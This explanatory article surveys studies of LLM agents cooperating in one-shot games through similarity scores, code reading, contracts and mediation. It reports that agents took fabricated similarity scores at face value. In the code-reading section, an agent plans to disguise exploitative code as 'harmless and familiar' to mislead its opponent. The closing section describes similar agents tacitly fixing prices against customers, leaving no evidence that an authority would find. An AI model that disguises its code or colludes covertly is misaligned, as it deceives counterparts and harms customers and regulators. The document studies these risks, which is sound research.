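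The models' written reasoning may help explain Haiku's decline. In one answer at 100% similarity, Haiku wrote that defecting was the dominant action and that an identical reasoner would also see this, so both would defect. If a model settles on defection before considering similarity, a higher similarity score can only confirm its choice. In Hofstadter's argument, the agent must first accept that the two choices will match and then ask which matching pair is better.

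The models that cooperated did not do so out of generosity. Kundu and colleagues had another model label the considerations in each answer. Self-interest was important for every model at every level, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent.

### What the models take the number to mean

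Some of the models' answers treat a similarity score as the similarity level b, for which the threshold for cooperating in this game is 50%. Others treat it as the probability that the two choices match, for which the threshold is 75%. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that a partner that didn't follow its choice would defect. It calculated expected payoffs of 0.8 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and put the threshold at 50%. At 80%, Haiku compared 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which are the expected payoffs if a partner that doesn't match its choice makes the opposite one. Kundu and colleagues found the first assumption much more often than the second.

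The two readings are easier to tell apart when cooperation has a larger benefit. With G at 5 or 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%. The threshold for matching never falls below 50%, so these models were treating the score roughly as b. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the theory. It switched sharply at 50% with high reasoning effort, but gradually with low effort.

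The same model can interpret a similarity score differently in different games. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other gives way. If both go straight, each loses 10. At a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight, so two Gemma agents that both saw this score would crash. Kundu and colleagues attribute this choice to the idea that a completely different partner will do the opposite, whereas at b = 0 the partner's choice is independent of the model's.

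Wording also affects whether some models cooperate. Kundu and colleagues replaced "90% similar" with "10% different", and reworded every other level the same way. Gemini's behaviour hardly changed, but Gemma now cooperated only at 0% different and Haiku never cooperated. If two funds received the same information in different words, one could cooperate while the other defected.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even without seeing a similarity score, when the prompt mentioned that somebody had computed one but that it was unavailable.

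A third player made cooperation harder. In a public goods game, where three players share the proceeds of their contributions, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never cooperated at all. Gemini cooperated at high rates at scores of 60% or higher. The theoretical threshold is 50% here too, but Kundu and colleagues point out that at this score both partners would follow only a quarter of the time. An agent that waits until both are likely to follow is stricter than it needs to be, because one follower is enough to make up for its contribution.

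These results may not hold for real sums of money. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference in the one-shot dilemma. But *More at Stake* (2026), a study of the repeated game, found that the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt both affected cooperation. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under instructions to be selfish than under instructions to be cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative instructions. A fund should therefore test its agent with the figures and language it will use in practice.

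Kundu and colleagues chose models of modest and similar cost, so more capable models may behave differently. They cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If those attitudes carry over into actions, more capable models should respond more strongly to similarity.

### A correlated stranger

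A similarity score doesn't involve code, so it could in principle help agents whose programs have little in common. But a model might cooperate with a similar partner only because it takes the partner for another copy of itself. Kundu and colleagues cite some evidence that a partner's identity affects how models behave. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models in a repeated public goods game changed their contributions when told that they were playing with their own named model instead of "another AI agent".

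Za and colleagues tested this explanation as part of a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. They varied whether the partner was a copy or a stranger separately from whether it was correlated, meaning that it could be expected to reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated equally with correlated strangers and correlated copies, which showed that what had looked like self-recognition was an inference about how the partner would decide.

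The funds' agents could cooperate even if they run on different models with different prompts, provided each expects the other's decision to match its own.

However, agents that run on the same model may still make different decisions. Za and colleagues found that identical instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families. If two funds run their agents on different models, adding that instruction to both prompts could make the agents' decisions diverge. If both funds use the same model, the decisions could diverge when only one fund adds it.

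A fund could try to predict its partner's behaviour directly. Za and colleagues' method used only 5 to 10 test scenarios to explain about half of the variation in how a model behaved in new ones (R² averaged 0.51 and was 0.70 at best). The predictions are useful given so few scenarios, but incomplete.

### Scores based on dice

In their first experiments, Kundu and colleagues did not tell the models where the score came from. They then told five of the models that it came from one of ten tests, and gave a description and sample questions for each. Seven were published benchmarks on subjects such as moral choices, personality and expert knowledge. One was the similarity game itself. The last two were controls in which an outside process rolled dice or tossed coins for each agent and ignored anything the agent wrote.

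A high score on the controls, which used dice and coins, shows only that two random sequences happened to agree. The models were told how often random sequences agree and were asked to think hard about how important the test was. Gemini and Haiku still cooperated more as the score rose. GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual, so we can't tell whether it noticed the problem. Only DeepSeek and Gemma discounted the control scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

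Kundu and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. The habit could cost a fund a lot of money. A defector gains from faking similarity only if the trick works more than half the time, but it works almost every time against an agent that accepts any high number.

Which real benchmark the score came from also made little difference. A model that cooperated at 80% similarity on moral questions also cooperated at 80% similarity on a questionnaire with items such as how much one would like to drive a bus. Naming a source did make Haiku more consistent, whether the source was a benchmark or a coin. Its cooperation then rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60% upwards.

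### Scores based on real answers

Kundu and colleagues next computed real scores for every pairing of the five models. They took 150 questions from each of four benchmarks: TRAIT (personality), MoralChoice (moral decisions), a set of Newcomb-like problems (decision theory) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge). One kind of score was how often the two models gave the same answer. For the other, a model saw its partner's answers, explanations or both and rated how similar it was to its partner, without seeing its own answers or knowing what the rating was for. The models then saw only the score when they played the dilemma.

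The table gives their mean payoffs, where 1 is full defection and 2 is full cooperation.

| Benchmark | Agreement between answers | Model's rating from answers and explanations | Rating from answers only | Rating from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| TRAIT | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| MoralChoice | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

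With the same five models playing the same game, agreement on moral and personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain, while agreement on Humanity's Last Exam recovered almost none. The models answered the exam's very hard questions so differently that their agreement scores were low, and they defected. Choosing the wrong test can therefore cause nearly as much missed cooperation as the copy test does.

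The models gave each other high ratings on all four benchmarks, including the exam. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on the benchmark or the model being judged. On TRAIT, models that saw only the partner's explanations gave much higher ratings than models that saw only its answers. This is a weakness if the partner knows it will be rated, because persuasive explanations are easy to write.

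The averages also don't show exploitation. When G is 2, each decision to cooperate adds exactly 1 to the players' combined payoff, so a mean of 1.73 shows that 73% of decisions were cooperative but not how many of those were reciprocated. GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five players, defected in all the earlier versions of the dilemma. If it did so again, the mean could not exceed 1.80, even if the other four always cooperated.

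The best result in the table is exactly 1.80. If GPT 5.4 mini always defected, the other four models cooperated every time, even with it. Counting one game against each of the five models, including a copy of itself, GPT 5.4 mini would then average 2.6 and the others 1.6. Apart from answer agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, the scores ranged from 62% to 99%, so a constant defector scored much like the other models and the cooperators had no warning.

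A better score would compare how the agents play the dilemma. Kundu and colleagues designed a test that compares two agents' chances of cooperating at every similarity level from 0% to 100%, but they did not use it to score these matches. A score from this test could still mislead if it averaged over all the levels. Suppose Fund 1's agent always defects, while Fund 2's defects below 50%, tosses a coin at 50% and cooperates above it. The two agree at the five lowest levels, half the time at 50%, and never at the five highest, for an average of 50%. The defector would therefore score exactly at the threshold for cooperation. The score would be 0 if it compared only the levels above 50%, in line with Oesterheld's suggestion to look at what policies do against similar opponents.

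### Contracts, mediators and similarity

Similarity is only one way to get language models to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several others across six models and four games. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) presents that study and the work on similarity scores as parts of one research programme.

Under contracting, the players can agree on payments that depend on what each does. If each fund that gives to the climate receives a payment worth more than 1 from the other, giving to the climate becomes the better action whatever the other does, and the payments cancel out when both give. Under mediation, players can let a trusted third party act for them. In both cases, the models proposed the terms and voted on them. The other mechanisms were repeated play and reputation. Under reputation, players change partners and see a record of each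 new partner's past behaviour. A second version also included the records of the partner's former partners.

| Mechanism | Share of possible gain, average of four games | Mean payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting | 0.801 | 1.843 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.833 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 1.770 |
| Reputation | 0.321 | 1.407 |
| Reputation with longer records | 0.227 | 1.358 |
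| None | 0.072 | 1.097 |

Kundu and colleagues place their 72% second in this ranking, just above mediation, by comparing a result from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with averages over four games, some of them harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma column, 1.71 to 1.73 would come fourth, behind repetition, and the best result, 1.80, would come third instead of level with contracting. Similarity scores also did worse in the public goods game, one of the four, so averaging over all the games would probably lower their rank further.

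The studies also tested different sets of models, so any ranking is rough. GPT-4o did poorly under mediation and lowered the average in Tewolde and colleagues' study, while a model that appears to defect unconditionally lowered the average in Kundu and colleagues' study.

The mechanisms differ more in what happens to such a defector. A player who refuses to sign up with a mediator faces defection and gets at most 1. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which better-performing models became more common, and the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose to 2 under both mediation and contracting. Nobody appears to have run the same simulation for similarity scores. If the scores stayed high and four models kept relying on them, the defector would get 2.6 while they got 1.6, so it would become more common until hardly any cooperators were left.

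Contracting and mediation need an enforceable payment or a trusted third party with control over the money. A similarity score needs neither, but someone has to compute it honestly, and the evidence so far suggests that language models won't check it.

### Models that read their partner's code

An agent that can see its partner's code can use that instead of relying on a number. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its text. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library and asked the models to predict whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates.

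To check that the models were following the logic, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names. In a harder version, they also replaced all function and variable names with meaningless strings. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% with the strategies' names replaced and 84.2% on the fully obfuscated code. These changes would defeat the copy test, but they barely affected the model's accuracy. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

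An accuracy of 84% could be enough to sustain cooperation between the funds. Suppose Fund 2's agent cooperates whenever it judges Fund 1's program to be cooperative. It wrongly rejects a cooperative program with probability r and wrongly accepts a defector with probability m. Fund 1 gets G(1 − r) if its program cooperates and 1 + Gm if it defects, so defecting doesn't pay as long as

r + m ≤ 1 − 1/G.

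For the funds, the limit is 1/2. If o4-mini's errors on obfuscated code were equally common in both directions, r and m would each be about 0.16, for a total of 0.32.

But the test was easier than the funds' problem in two ways. Its programs faced a partner that always cooperates, so the models didn't have to work out how two programs respond to each other. The programs also came from a research library, and their authors had no reason to mislead the models. A fund that wants to defect would look for code that the other fund's model misreads, and could raise m well above 0.16.

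Language models can write such code. In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents that they could mislead their opponents. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one of these agents planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. It would copy the opponent's helper functions word for word so that its program looked "harmless and familiar", and avoid any mention of looking ahead. Copying the functions would also raise any score based on textual similarity. On average, though, the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

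Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write pairs of programs that were tolerant versions of CliqueBot. The model wrote the two programs in each pair independently, and each was supposed to cooperate if its opponent's code was similar enough to its own. The programs could use tools such as text matching and keyword searches, but they couldn't call a language model while they played. In ten runs of 20 rounds each, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated 305 times out of 306.

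The two figures suggest that cooperation was nearly all or nothing. Of the 400 moves, 342 were cooperative, but only 37 of the 94 moves that opened a game or followed a defection were. This would fit a pattern in which about eight of the ten pairs cooperated almost throughout and the other two rarely did.

It isn't clear how much of this success came from comparing code. The programs could also see the history of the game, and the prompt suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat when code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and followed this advice would have cooperated every time. The one-shot dilemma has no history, so the opening moves are the relevant evidence for the funds, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report them separately. The experiment shows that independently written programs can avoid much of CliqueBot's missed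 cooperation, but none of the programs faced a defector, so it provides no evidence about whether defectors could exploit them. The prompt's other suggestions, such as counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code, are keyword tests that a defector could easily pass.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Both errors concern losses to the principals, but cooperation that benefits the principals can harm other people. In the Traveler's Dilemma, one of the games that Kundu and colleagues used, two competing sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. The seller with the lower price wins customers from the other, so each has a reason to undercut, and standard reasoning leads both to charge 2. In the "cooperative" outcome, both charge 5, and customers pay more.

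Customers would call that price-fixing, although the sellers made no agreement and exchanged no messages. An authority looking for evidence of communication between the companies would find none, even though the shared score had the same effect. Gemini responded to similarity scores here much as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So did DeepSeek, except that it mostly undercut at a score of 100%.

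Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that widespread similarity can make many agents fail in the same way at once, for example in financial markets. They add that fabricated scores could manipulate agents already in use, and they advise against using scores that nobody can verify. Tewolde and colleagues warn that contracts and mediators may also enable such collusion, so the risk is not limited to similarity.

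Verifying that the similarity score is accurate protects Fund 2 from a defector that poses as a similar agent, but it would also help two sellers keep their prices high. When the two funds cooperate by both giving to the climate, neither town gets its streets cleaned. Whether two agents should be able to recognise each other as similar therefore depends on the game and on who else it affects.
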